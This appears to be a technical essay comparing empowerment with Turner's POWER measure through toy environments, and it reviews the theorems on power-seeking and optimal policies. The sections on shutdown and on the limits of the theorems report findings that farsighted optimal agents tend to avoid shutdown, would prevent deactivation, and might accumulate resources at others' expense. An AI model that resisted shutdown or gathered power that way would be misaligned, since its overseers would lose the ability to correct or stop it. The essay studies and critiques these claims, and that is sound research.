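| Average of a million independent household preferences | 0.5002 | 0.500 |
| Every goal gives 1 for on and 0 for off | 1 | 1 |
| As above, but 1 per cent of goals are reversed | 1 | 0.99 |

In the second row, each goal assigns every home one uniform draw for having electricity and another for not having it, and the reward is the average over all homes. Some homes score higher with the electricity on and others with it off, and these differences almost exactly cancel out, so a single button for the whole city adds almost nothing to POWER. A million separate buttons would raise POWER to 0.667, because the agent could choose the better setting for each home. Under this distribution, precise control therefore increases POWER, much as it increases empowerment.

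The third row is closer to real life, because nearly everyone wants electricity. The button adds nothing to POWER in that row, because no goal in the distribution rewards a blackout. If one goal in a hundred did, the button would add 0.01. POWER measures what an option is worth to the agent that has it, so a destructive option adds to POWER only to the extent that the agent might want the destruction.

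Amodei and colleagues were concerned about harm to other people, which suggests measuring the householders' power instead of the agent's. Suppose each home has a lamp that its owner can switch on or off while there is electricity. A blackout then takes 1 bit of empowerment from every household, or a million bits in total if the households are independent. One bit correctly measures the agent's choice, but not how much that choice affects everyone else.

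Penalties based on the agent's own options can also backfire. Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent with a penalty on empowerment might destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. A penalty on POWER under uniform rewards would create the same incentive, since smashing the vase reduces two final states to one. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) argues that penalising a loss of empowerment instead would miss some side effects. This could happen with the button, for example, because a permanent blackout reduces the agent's empowerment by one bit, the same as breaking a lamp switch.

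### Influence and attainable value

An agent without the button has the maximum POWER of 1 when every goal favours electricity, although it has no influence over the supply. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) makes the general objection that POWER mixes control with luck, so a state that brings high rewards whatever the agent does has high POWER. Empowerment ignores rewards and depends only on whether different actions lead to distinguishable results. In a state with no exit, which Jung and colleagues call "dead", empowerment is zero at every n, whereas POWER under uniform rewards is 0.5.

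The same paper also faults empowerment for having no connection to rewards, which means that a loss of empowerment doesn't show which of their own goals a person can still achieve. Someone who loses the seven switches and gains the four doors has lost 5.3 bits of empowerment but can now do everything they wanted to do.

Subtracting what the agent would get without making a choice would remove luck from POWER, but this requires a definition of not choosing. For the agent with the button, when every goal favours electricity, leaving the button alone yields 1 and tossing a coin yields 0.5, so the corrected figure is 0 if not choosing means leaving the button alone and 0.5 if it means tossing a coin. Amodei and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in choosing a passive baseline for side effects, since a robot that suddenly stops acting while it carries a heavy box may not be passive at all.

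Empowerment correctly measures how many different results an agent can reliably bring about in all of these cases, including the 9 bits for the switches and the single bit for the blackout. POWER correctly measures how well the agent could do by its own goals, but only under a distribution that resembles those goals. The person in the hub is better off with the doors, but neither measure ranks the doors higher until someone specifies that the rooms matter and the switches don't.

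## How far do the verdicts depend on the modeller's choices?

Deciding that the rooms matter and the switches don't is one of several choices that a modeller makes before either measure produces a number.

| | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Which outcomes count as different | The sensor | The state space |
| What the agent can do | The action set | The action set, through the transitions |
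| How far ahead to look | The number of steps, n | The discount rate, γ |
| How much each outcome is worth | Not needed | The reward distribution |

### Sensors, actions and horizons

Changing the sensor can reverse a ranking by empowerment. Suppose the study is the only room in the four-room house with a window, and the robot's sensor reports only whether it is in daylight. One press from the kitchen leads to either a dark room or a light one, so the kitchen has 1 bit of one-step empowerment. The hall has none, because one press from there leads to the cupboard or the kitchen, which are both dark. If the sensor instead reports whether the robot is locked in, the hall has 1 bit and the kitchen has none. Salge and colleagues similarly conclude from the experiments with the box that the state with the highest empowerment can depend on the agent's sensors and actions, not just on the world.

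The action set matters in the same way. Suppose the kitchen has a radio and the robot has a microphone. If the modeller adds a button for the radio, the kitchen's one-step empowerment rises from 1 to 1.58 bits. Adding a button that only duplicates an existing one changes neither measure.

A horizon can be too short or too long. With one step and five actions, an agent in the maze can reach at most five cells. Salge and colleagues point out that with a short horizon, an agent locked in a small room can score as high as one in an open field. With 100 steps, the agent can get from any cell of the 10 × 10 maze to any other, so every cell scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. The differences in POWER between cells also disappear as γ approaches 1.

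### Changing the reward distribution

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER is sensitive to the reward distribution. The next table shows how much the values can change in the four-room house at γ = 0.9. Each row uses a different distribution, which puts all the probability on one goal: being in a particular room.

| Only room with a reward | POWER of hall | POWER of cupboard | POWER of kitchen | POWER of study |
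|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cupboard | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Study | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When only the cupboard has a reward, the cupboard, which has no exit, scores 1 and the kitchen scores 0. So anyone who claims that the kitchen offers more power than the cupboard has to explain what that means when some reward distributions contradict it.

### Orbits and the "most" relation

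Turner and colleagues base their explanation on permutations. A permutation of a reward function keeps the same rewards but changes which state gets which. All the resulting versions make up the reward function's orbit. The four rows of the table are one orbit, since each has one reward of 1 and three rewards of 0. The kitchen has more POWER than the cupboard in two rows, less in one and the same in one.

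A reward distribution has an orbit too, because a permutation can be applied to every reward function in it. Turner and colleagues then compare two states by something like a vote among the members of an orbit. They write

POWER(s) ≥most POWER(s′)

if, in every orbit of bounded reward distributions, the members that give s more POWER are at least as numerous as those that give s′ more. It follows that s has at least as much POWER as s′ in at least half of every orbit, counting ties. The word "every" makes this a strong condition, because a single orbit in which s lost the vote would break it.

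By their Proposition 6.6, POWER(s) ≥most POWER(s′) at every discount rate from 0 to 1 if the visit distributions available from s contain a copy of the non-dominated ones from s′. They contain a copy if some way of swapping states in pairs turns each non-dominated visit distribution from s′ into one available from s.

From the cupboard, the robot's only plan is to stay there. Swapping the cupboard and the kitchen turns this plan into "stay in the kitchen", which is available from the kitchen, so the proposition applies. From the kitchen, the robot can also move to the study and stay there, a plan with no counterpart from the cupboard. Because of this extra plan, the relation doesn't hold in reverse when γ is strictly between 0 and 1.

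### The proof by swapping rewards

The proof for a single reward function uses c, k and s for the rewards of the cupboard, kitchen and study. After normalisation, the robot gets c if it starts in the cupboard and the larger of k and s if it starts in the kitchen. If the cupboard is better, c is larger than both k and s. When the rewards of the cupboard and kitchen are swapped, the robot gets only k in the cupboard but can get c by staying in the kitchen, so the kitchen is better.

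Every reward function that favours the cupboard therefore has a partner that favours the kitchen. No two of these functions share a partner, because repeating the swap restores the original. So at least as many reward functions in the orbit favour the kitchen as favour the cupboard.

The same swap works for distributions, although POWER is then an average over many goals. Suppose the cupboard contains the robot's charger, and an engineer thinks that the robot's goal is to be in the cupboard with probability 0.6, in the kitchen with probability 0.2 and in the study with probability 0.2. The cupboard has a POWER of 0.6 and the kitchen has 0.4. After the swap, the cupboard has 0.2 and the kitchen has 0.8. In order, the four values are:

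cupboard after (0.2) ≤ kitchen before (0.4) < cupboard before (0.6) ≤ kitchen after (0.8).

The middle inequality is the assumption that the cupboard started with more POWER. The other two hold for any distribution because the robot can stay in the kitchen. Before the swap, staying there earns what the cupboard earns afterwards, and after the swap it earns what the cupboard earned before. Of the 12 versions in this distribution's orbit, seven give the kitchen more POWER, three give the cupboard more and two give a tie.

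If rewards are independent and identically distributed, permuting them leaves the distribution unchanged, so its orbit has only one member. A result that holds for at least half of the orbit must then hold for that distribution. The kitchen therefore has at least as much POWER as the cupboard under any bounded distribution of this kind, and more if the distribution is continuous and 0 < γ < 1.

### Comparisons that the proposition leaves open

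Proposition 6.6 doesn't apply to every pair of states. At intermediate discount rates, it can't show that the hall has more POWER than the kitchen. A robot that starts in the kitchen can stay there, but one that starts in the hall has to leave at its first press, so no plan from the hall is a copy of staying in the kitchen.

A goal that gives each of the four rooms a different reward has 24 permutations. The hall scores higher than the kitchen in the eight where the cupboard's reward is larger than the kitchen's and the study's. The kitchen scores higher in the eight where the study has the largest of those three rewards, because the robot reaches the study one step sooner from the kitchen. The two rooms tie in the remaining eight. Each room therefore wins equally often, but uniform rewards give the hall more POWER on average because it wins by larger margins.

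The proposition also compares only two states at a time. As Turner and colleagues note, the permutations that rank state A below state B need not be the ones that rank B below C. If each ranking holds for two thirds of an orbit, both may hold together for as little as one third.

### Permutations with unequal probabilities

The larger limitation is that the "most" relation counts every permutation equally. Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that some members of an orbit may be more likely to occur than others. In the engineer's charger example, seven of the 12 permutations favour the kitchen, but several of them describe a robot that is drawn to the kitchen or the study as if the charger were there. The engineer knows that the charger is in the cupboard, so for this robot the cupboard has more POWER. The engineer has no reason to revise that verdict just because most permutations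 favour the kitchen.

Goals may also have unequal probabilities because people tend to choose goals that they can state briefly, and a permuted version of a brief goal may take much longer to state. The instruction "swap the cupboard and the kitchen" adds little in a small house, but describing a swap in a large environment may require specifying thousands of pairs of states. If each extra bit of description halves a goal's probability, a swap that takes 100 bits to describe could make the permuted goal 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely than the original, even though each still counts as one full vote.

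Turner and colleagues say in their discussion that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking in environments with the right structure. There is prior information, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they reply that it may still be hard to find the members of an orbit that don't reward harmful power-seeking. That is plausible, but it is a claim about designers that the proposition doesn't establish. A modeller who wants POWER to describe a particular system has to find a reward distribution that fits the system, for example from its training tasks.

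### A log of past actions

Even with a fixed type of reward distribution, the result can depend on how the modeller describes the world. Suppose each state in a deterministic world records the agent's location and every action it has taken so far. Two routes to the same room now end in different states because their action histories differ. Every action leads to a new state that no other path reaches, so the state graph is a uniform tree.

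If rewards are independent and identically distributed over these new states, the tree looks the same from every point, so every state has the same POWER. In a finite model the log must end, and states with the same number of actions left then have equal POWER.

For example, suppose a run in the four-room house ends after two presses, and the robot then collects the reward for its final state forever. If the robot first presses "left", it enters the locked cupboard. Without a log, only one final state is possible from there, so the cupboard's POWER under uniform rewards is 0.5. With a log, "left, left" and "left, right" lead to different final states, and the cupboard's POWER rises to 0.667. This equals the POWER of the kitchen, which has two possible final states with or without the log.

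When actions are noisy, adding a log can reverse the ranking. Suppose "right" moves the robot from the kitchen to the study only half the time. Without the log, the kitchen's POWER is 0.583, higher than the cupboard's 0.5. With the log, the kitchen's POWER is 0.646, lower than the cupboard's 0.667. This is because the robot in the cupboard fully controls what the log records, while pressing "right" in the kitchen leaves the final state partly to chance.

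Empowerment fails in a parallel way if the sensor reads the log. An agent with |𝒜| actions has |𝒜|ⁿ sequences of n actions. In a deterministic world, each now leads to its own reading, so

𝔈 = log₂ |𝒜|ⁿ = n log₂ |𝒜| bits in every state.

If the agent's final sensor reading included an accurate log of its actions, ten-step empowerment in the 10 × 10 maze would be 23.2 bits in every cell, instead of varying between 4.50 and 6.41. Noise elsewhere in the world would make no difference, because the final reading would still contain the whole sequence of actions.

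Salge and colleagues describe the same problem for an agent that can sense all its past actions. They call it the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an all-knowing, all-powerful agent finds no state better than any other. They add that the gods in the Trojan War had to act through humans with limited knowledge and power. A milder version affects "interleaved" empowerment, in which some sensor readings come before some of the actions. They note that this quantity partly reflects the richness of the action history itself.

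### Turner's reply

A forum user called ofer objected to Turner that POWER depends on the modeller's arbitrary choices unless the modeller picks the reward distribution well. In ofer's example, a student records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the modeller includes the blog in the state, all states have equal POWER. Turner replied in a post, *MDPs are not subjective*, whose forum version is titled *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*.

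Turner writes that he used to agree but no longer does. A trained policy maps observations to actions, and its engineers have already decided how to encode both. If the next observation depends only on the current one and the latest action, these encodings and the task's dynamics determine the MDP. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, someone might claim that the "game over" screen shown after the player dies is really five googolplex different states, which would make dying the choice with the most options. Turner replies that this is a claim about the encoding, which anyone can check, and that it is false.

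In an exchange with ofer, Turner accepted that every state in the logged model has equal POWER if rewards are independent and identically distributed (IID) over the new states. But he pointed out that the original distribution is no longer IID when carried over to the logged model, because it gives the same reward to every state with the same room, whatever the log contains. Under the carried-over distribution, the cupboard in the two-press example has a POWER of 0.5 again.

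Turner and ofer still disagreed about what the equality means. Turner held that if goals can depend on the log in any way, most of them give no reason to prefer one kind of action, so no state deserves a higher score. But ofer thought it made no sense that a log with no effect on anything could remove the usual reasons for seeking power. The log might also exist without anyone adding it, ofer argued, because in a deterministic world with reversible physics the present state generally reveals what happened before. Turner replied that the log in the argument is unusual because it keeps recording the agent's choices even after the agent has been destroyed, which a security camera, for example, would not do.

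Turner's post rules out inventing extra states for an agent whose encoding is known. However, it doesn't specify the reward distribution, and some encodings do contain a log of past actions. If a program writes text and its state is everything it has written so far, each choice of word leads to a new state and no two paths meet. By Turner's criterion, this tree is the correct model. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, all states with the same amount left to write have the same POWER. Any difference between them has to come from a more specific distribution over goals.

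One can make a similar reply for empowerment, because an agent's body determines what it can sense. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, describe empowerment as measuring the options "available and visible to the organism". The body of a particular animal or robot settles which sensor to use, but the modeller must still decide whether memory counts as part of the sensor's reading. If a robot remembers every button it has pressed and that memory counts, its empowerment is the same everywhere.

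### What a user has to justify

Some comparisons need much less justification than others. The cupboard has zero empowerment over any number of steps, whatever the sensor reports about the robot's location, so it can never rank above the kitchen. The kitchen also has at least as much POWER as the cupboard in at least half of every orbit. Someone who says the cupboard offers fewer options therefore has to defend only two choices: leaving a log of past actions out of the model, and assuming that the robot has no special reason to prefer the cupboard, such as a charger there.

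The comparison between the hall and the kitchen depends much more on the modeller's choices. Their ranking by empowerment depends on the number of steps and on whether the route counts, and the hall's advantage in POWER under uniform rewards can disappear in a vote over the permutations of a single goal. Before concluding anything from a higher score for the hall, a user of empowerment has to show that the horizon fits the problem and that the route doesn't matter. A user of POWER has to show that the discount rate suits the agent and that the reward distribution resembles the goals it might have.

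## Do optimal policies move towards states of high POWER or high empowerment?

A state can score high on both measures even if few agents have a reason to go there. Turner and colleagues use a separate quantity, optimality probability, to describe where agents tend to go. An action's optimality probability is the chance that it is optimal for a reward function drawn at random from the reward distribution.

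In the hall of the four-room house, going left earns the cupboard's reward c at every step. Going right earns the kitchen's reward k for one step, then the larger of k and the study's reward s. With independent uniform rewards between 0 and 1, the chance that c is below any value v is simply v. The probability that right is optimal therefore equals the average normalised value of going right:

(1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 2/3 = 1/2 + γ/6.

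This gives 0.65 at γ = 0.9 and approaches 2/3 as γ approaches 1. The kitchen also has more POWER and more empowerment than the cupboard, so here most goals lead the robot towards the state with more of both.

### Keeping a copy of the other options

Proposition 6.9 in the paper gives conditions under which this happens for most goals. It compares two actions, a and a′, by the visit distributions available after each. Suppose those available after a contain a copy of those available after a′, meaning, as before, that swapping some states in pairs turns every visit distribution after a′ into one after a. Two results then hold at every discount rate from 0 to 1.

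- Action a tends to seek more POWER than a′, provided that the agent can't return to its current state after taking a′.
- Action a tends to be optimal over a′, provided that the agent can reach the states beyond the two actions only by taking one of them (or an equivalent action) in its current state.

"Tends" again means that, within every orbit, a scores higher than a′ for at least as many reward distributions as it scores lower. If a also leaves open a non-dominated plan with no counterpart after a′, the reverse relations fail when γ is strictly between 0 and 1.

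The hall meets all these conditions. As in the comparison of POWER, swapping the cupboard and the kitchen turns the only plan on the left into one available on the right, and going on to the study has no counterpart on the left. The robot also can't return to the hall, and it has only two buttons.

Like the proof for POWER, this proof swaps rewards to turn every goal that strictly favours left into one that favours right. For example, at γ = 0.5, left is optimal for the earlier goal that gives 1 for the study, 0.6 for the cupboard and nothing for the other rooms, but right is optimal for seven of the 12 versions in its orbit. At γ = 0.9, right is optimal for eight.

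Turner gave AXRP the example of wanting to go shopping and either asking a friend for a lift or telling the friend that you hate them. After asking, you can still do everything you could have done after the insult, and you might also get a lift. Turner and colleagues similarly expect optimal policies to avoid breaking a vase at the start of a task, because breaking it only removes options.

Turner also called the requirement "delicate", because one set of options has to fit exactly inside the other. Suppose a robot is at a fork where left leads to one final room and right leads to a landing with doors to three final rooms. Because the robot can't stay on the landing, no plan on the right matches going left and spending every later step in the same room, so the proposition doesn't apply.

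This can change the outcome. Suppose γ is 0.5 and a goal assigns the rewards 0, 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, 0.9999 and 1 to the fork, the landing and the four final rooms in some order. Going right is better only if the landing and the best of the three right-hand rooms both have a higher reward than the left-hand room. This holds for 45 per cent of the permutations, so going left is better for most of them. Yet if all permutations are equally likely, the landing has a POWER of 0.999 and the left-hand room 0.815.

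The landing's POWER excludes the landing's own reward, which the robot necessarily receives as it passes through. This matters for a goal like this one, which is mainly to avoid the worst places. If the robot could stay on the landing, the proposition would apply and going right would be optimal for exactly half of the permutations.

An earlier version of the paper proves that the transitions alone don't always determine which action is more likely to be optimal, even if rewards are independent and identically distributed. In one example, two actions are equally likely to be optimal under uniform rewards. With a distribution that favours high rewards, the probability that one of them is optimal rises to as much as 0.54.

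### Where farsighted agents end up

The reward on the landing stops mattering if only long-run reward counts. Turner and colleagues use recurrent state distributions, or RSDs, to describe the share of time that a policy spends in each state in the long run. An RSD is the limit of (1 − γ) times a visit distribution as γ approaches 1. From the hall, the robot has four RSDs: all its time in the cupboard, all in the kitchen, all in the study, or half in the kitchen and half in the study. The hall's share is zero in all four because the robot spends only one step there.

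A policy is average-optimal if it obtains the highest average reward per step in the long run. Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of RSDs, D and D′, that the agent can reach from the same state. It has two conditions:

1. D contains a copy of D′.
2. The non-dominated RSDs outside the two sets involve none of the states that appear in D or D′.

Average-optimal policies then tend to end up in D rather than D′. The reverse does not hold if D also contains a non-dominated RSD with no counterpart in D′.

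The fork with the landing meets both conditions, with the three right-hand rooms as D and the left-hand room as D′. If the left-hand room has the highest reward, swapping its reward with that of any right-hand room makes going right optimal. Each goal for which left is strictly better therefore corresponds to three for which right is better. If the rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, going right is better with probability 3/4.

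The theorem needs just one of these swaps, so it guarantees only that right wins or ties the vote. Turner and colleagues leave open whether a million such swaps would make the tendency stronger. In his dissertation, Turner later proved lower bounds on the tendency's strength that grow with the amount of power the agent can gain.

Proposition 6.12 gives the matching result for POWER. If one state's RSDs include a copy of another state's non-dominated RSDs, the first state has at least as much POWER at γ = 1 under most versions of any bounded reward distribution. In the fork, POWER under uniform rewards is 3/4 on the landing and 1/2 in the left-hand room.

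Turner and colleagues expect theorem 6.13 to apply widely because many environments repeat the same structure. For example, if a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, its RSDs include three similar sets, one for each room.

### Shutdown and Pac-Man

Corollary 6.14 concerns states in which the agent can stay forever. If the agent can reach at least two such states, average-optimal policies tend not to settle in any given one. If it can reach at least three, the reverse claim, that these policies tend to settle in a given one, is false.

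This result is weak for most states. In the four-room house, it applies to the kitchen and the study as much as to the cupboard, since each is the best place to stay for a third of goals. The robot may still enter the kitchen, which it must cross to reach the study. But an agent can't leave a terminal state, so it has to avoid entering one if staying elsewhere would be better.

Models of a task often represent shutdown as a terminal state. Turner and colleagues therefore conclude that average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown in many such tasks. Suppose a robot's only long-run options are to switch off for good or settle in one of 99 other states. If the states' rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, shutdown is best for only one reward function in a hundred. The argument assumes only that the robot can avoid shutdown and has other places to settle, not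 that it fears death.

The Pac-Man example keeps the rules of the game but drops the usual score. If the player moves left, a ghost catches them and the game ends on a "game over" screen that shows the final position. If the player goes the other way, thousands of other long-run outcomes remain possible, including final screens from later levels. Turner explained on AXRP that if a goal gives a high reward to the screen after this ghost, exchanging two rewards produces a goal that gives it to the screen after dying on level 53 instead. Because survival leaves so many more outcomes available, staying alive is optimal for most goals, although few of them resemble the real score.

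Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that this depends on what the screen shows. If every game ended on the same screen, an agent that cares only about the long-run average would have no reason to delay reaching it. Turner agreed that the tendency to stay alive might then disappear, and that perfectly farsighted agents would be a poor model of what to expect. He suggested using a discount rate close to but below 1, so that rewards during the game still count.

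### A detour through a more powerful state

Like Turner's teleportation example, a small change to the house shows that the definition of POWER doesn't guarantee that moving towards it is optimal. Suppose the cupboard no longer locks, and pressing right there now leads to the kitchen. A very patient robot in the cupboard can settle in any of three rooms, so the cupboard's POWER near γ = 1 rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The kitchen's POWER is still 2/3, so going left from the hall is now the POWER-seeking action.

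The unlocked door has no effect on the optimality probabilities. Write d for the normalised value of going right from the hall. If the robot goes left and then moves on to the kitchen, it earns

(1 − γ)c + γd,

a weighted average of staying in the cupboard and going straight to the kitchen. It can't be better than both, so no goal gives the robot a new reason to go left. As γ approaches 1, left is still optimal with probability 1/3 and right with probability 2/3. Turner and colleagues report the same four numbers for a counterexample of their own. They also prove that an action can tend to seek more POWER, across every orbit, without tending to be optimal.

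In the blog post *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner withdraws the idea that agents simply seek out the states with the most power. Two researchers, Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy, had objected to an earlier interpretation of the theorems. Where an agent tends to go also depends on where it starts, and some powerful states are "just too out-of-the-way". For example, suppose you can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third career and still attend college afterwards. Trade school leaves all three careers open, but you should go there first only if the third career is the best one for you. If you want one of the other two, you should go straight to college.

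POWER gives the opposite answer because it adds up how much the agent gains, while optimality probability counts goals. Near γ = 1, the cupboard is the better starting point for a third of goals, by 1/4 on average. For the other two thirds, the kitchen is better, but only by the tiny amount of reward lost to a short delay. The average difference is therefore 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, which is the gap between the two POWER values, 3/4 and 2/3.

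Endpoint empowerment over two or more steps gives the same wrong answer if we use it to predict the robot's choice. It favours the cupboard, but most goals send the robot to the kitchen first. The robot can end in any of three rooms from the cupboard and either of two from the kitchen, so empowerment is 1.58 bits in the cupboard and 1 bit in the kitchen. Over one step, both rooms have 1 bit. The trajectory form also gives a tie, at n bits over n steps, because the two buttons now lead to different rooms wherever the robot is.

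Theorem 6.13 correctly predicts that the robot ends up in the kitchen or the study rather than the cupboard, but it doesn't predict which door the robot uses first. To predict the door, Turner and colleagues need the two actions to lead to separate sets of RSDs, as they do at a fork where neither choice can be undone. They think such forks are reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions.

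### Predicting the choice from a count of options

The results about optimal actions don't use POWER as a premise. Their conditions are about whether one set of visit distributions or RSDs contains a copy of another, and the results about POWER follow from similar conditions. Optimal actions therefore often lead to states of high POWER because optimality and POWER both depend on the available options, not because agents seek POWER.

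An early attempt to connect the two directly was a theorem that divides a state's POWER among the agent's plans, crediting each plan only for the goals for which it is best. For example, the hall's POWER of 3/4 near γ = 1 consists of 1/4 from the cupboard and 1/2 from the two rooms on the right. According to a comment under the post, when rewards are uniform, a set of plans that contributes 2K times as much POWER as another is at least K times as likely to be optimal. This gives the right answer for the unlocked cupboard, since the contributions are the same as before. But the post itself calls the result "a bit tautological", because finding the contributions already requires the optimality probabilities.

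If the set of options does the predicting, a simple count might work as well as POWER. It does at a deterministic fork where each final room is on only one side and γ approaches 1. Suppose there are l final rooms on the left and r on the right. With independent draws from any continuous distribution, each room is equally likely to be the best, so the odds in favour of right are r to l. In terms of long-run empowerment, written 𝔈,

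odds of right to left = 2^(𝔈 right − 𝔈 left).

In the choice between one room and three, the difference in empowerment is 1.58 bits, which gives odds of three to one in favour of the three rooms. Empowerment is the more convenient predictor here because it gives the odds without a reward distribution, while POWER depends on the distribution.

The next table compares the two measures in this fork and in four other choices. In each row, the agent chooses between a first and a second option, and rewards are uniform. Empowerment is calculated for endpoints over a long horizon, and γ is close to 1 except in the fourth row, where it is 0.9.

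| First option or second option | Empowerment in bits | POWER | Chance that first is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three final rooms or one | 1.58 or 0 | 0.75 or 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Unlocked cupboard or kitchen | 1.58 or 1 | 0.75 or 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Kitchen with study or kitchen with balcony | 1 or 1 | 0.67 or 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Eight final rooms after a corridor or one room now | 3 or 0 | 0.73 or 0.50 | 0.71 |
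| Three uncertain outcomes or two certain ones | 0.83 or 1 | 0.69 or 0.67 | 0.51 |

In the third row, endpoint empowerment gives a tie because it does not account for the forced return trips from the balcony. POWER, trajectory empowerment and theorem 6.13 all favour the kitchen with the study, as most goals do.

Discounting weakens the link between the count and the odds. The fourth row uses the earlier corridor of five forced moves. The count gives odds of eight to one, or a probability of 0.89, but the corridor is the better choice for only 71 per cent of goals at γ = 0.9 and 51 per cent at γ = 0.5. The delay also lowers POWER, but it doesn't lower empowerment as long as empowerment's horizon reaches the eight rooms.

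Noise causes more trouble because outcomes no longer count as whole options. The last row uses the earlier example, where each action reaches its target 85 per cent of the time. POWER is correctly, though only slightly, higher for the three uncertain outcomes, whereas empowerment is higher for the two certain ones. But POWER can also be wrong. It is higher for the uncertain outcomes once the success rate exceeds about 78 per cent, but they are more likely to contain the best choice only above about 82 per cent. Between those rates, the certain outcomes are better for more goals, but the uncertain ones are better by a larger margin for the rest.

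Theorem 6.13 doesn't apply to this choice, because swapping states can't turn a certain outcome into an 85 per cent chance of one. Turner told AXRP that he suspected a weaker version of the conclusions would still hold if a transition probability changed by 0.0001. But the published theorems require exact copies, and Turner and colleagues leave "almost similar" sets of RSDs to future work.

### The limits of the theorems

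Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold beyond optimal policies in finite, fully observed environments, but they don't prove it. Theorem 6.13 and its corollary cover agents that care only about long-run average reward. Because POWER changes smoothly with the discount rate γ, an action that strictly seeks POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. But the paper has no similar result connecting average-optimality to the probability that an action is optimal at those discount rates.

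Turner and colleagues go beyond their theorems when they discuss real systems. They say average-optimal agents would generally prevent people from deactivating them, if physically possible, and conjecture that farsighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. The first claim follows from the corollary only if shutdown is a terminal state the agent can avoid and the agent has other states to settle in. Proving the second would require a theory of several agents sharing an environment, and they acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others. They also state that their results don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power.

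Turner later became more critical of how people might apply this work. In May 2023 he added a note to his post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, which presents the theorems to a wider audience. He still considered its narrow technical claims correct, but called the post "practically irrelevant to alignment" because he thought it gave an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning.

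## Can POWER predict the goals a trained policy learns?

Turner's criticism of his own post concerns a gap in the theorems, which don't cover how the reward function that engineers use in training leads to the goal that the policy learns. A learned goal is whatever the policy reliably steers towards in both new and familiar situations. POWER can't identify that goal, because its definition takes a distribution over goals as an input.

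The robot in the earlier example earned its reward in the study, where a lamp was always lit. Suppose there is a probability p that it learned to seek the lamp and a probability 1 − p that it learned to seek the study, and someone then moves the lamp to the cupboard. The cupboard now has a POWER of p and the kitchen 1 − p. The cupboard ranks higher only if p is above one half, so we can't rank the two without already knowing something about p, which is what we wanted to find out.

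However, POWER can identify means that many goals share. The robot in the hall needs the right-hand door to reach either the kitchen or the study. An observer who doesn't know which of these rooms is its goal can still predict that the robot won't lock itself in the cupboard. Applying this to trained policies also requires an account of how training affects behaviour, which researchers have tried to supply in two ways.

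### Retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption that the agent is optimal. They consider any decision procedure that takes a parameter θ, such as a reward function, and returns the probability f of choosing an outcome from a given set. The procedure is retargetable from a set A to a set B if a single permutation φ reverses every preference for A:

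if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(B | φθ) > f(A | φθ).

In the earlier proofs, φ swapped the rewards of the cupboard and the kitchen, and the procedure was optimal choice. But the counting argument works for any procedure that responds to the swap in this way. If the procedure responds this way to n permutations, and no two of them turn parameters that favour A into the same new parameter, then every orbit contains at least n times as many parameters that favour B as favour A.

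Turner and Tadepalli use a simplified Pac-Man as an example. The player can end up dead beside the ghost, alive with a cherry or alive with an apple, and θ gives these outcomes utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each outcome with a probability proportional to e^(u/T), where u is its utility and the temperature T determines how random the agent is. If death is worth 10 and T is 1, the probability of survival is

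(e⁵ + e⁰) / (e¹⁰ + e⁵ + e⁰) ≈ 0.007.

If death swaps utilities with the fruit that was worth 5, this probability rises to 0.993. The next table compares the Boltzmann agent with a satisficer, which picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3. Each row covers two permutations, because the two fruits can exchange utilities.

| Utility of death | Utilities of the fruits | Survival, Boltzmann agent | Survival, satisficer |
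|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 and 0 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 10 and 0 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 10 and 5 | almost 1 | 1 |

The Boltzmann agent favours survival in four of the six permutations, as an optimal agent would. The satisficer favours survival in two and is indifferent in the other four. This is consistent with the theorem because no permutation makes it favour death. Turner and Tadepalli prove similar results for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes.

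The theorem also covers an agent that minimises utility, and one that picks one of the three outcomes at random and so survives two thirds of the time whatever θ is. A tendency to survive, in this sense, is therefore not evidence that an agent has a goal.

The result also depends on whether the procedure chooses a first action or a final outcome. Suppose an agent playing the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first actions and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If it cares only about a reward attached to its first action, at least four times as many permutations lead it to choose another action and die as lead it to climb down. An agent that chooses between final outcomes tends to climb down, because most of those outcomes require it to survive.

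Training can be retargetable, since it takes a reward function and produces a policy. Turner and Tadepalli consider a game in which the reward functions give points for the items the player holds at the end. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, explores too little to leave the first room under any of these reward functions, so changing the rewards can't retarget it to another room. A method that can explore three more rooms may find a sword there, in addition to the key in the first room. If it stays in the first room because the key is worth more, swapping the two rewards will make it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable in general, because a useful method has to work for many different tasks.

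With this approach, nobody needs to know the learned goal, because the theorem connects the training reward directly to behaviour. But someone has to show that the training method is retargetable between the outcomes in question. For advanced systems, Turner and Tadepalli only speculate that different rewards would produce different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. The theorem also counts permutations of the training reward, whereas engineers deliberately choose one reward function to train a policy.

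### Goals that fit the training data

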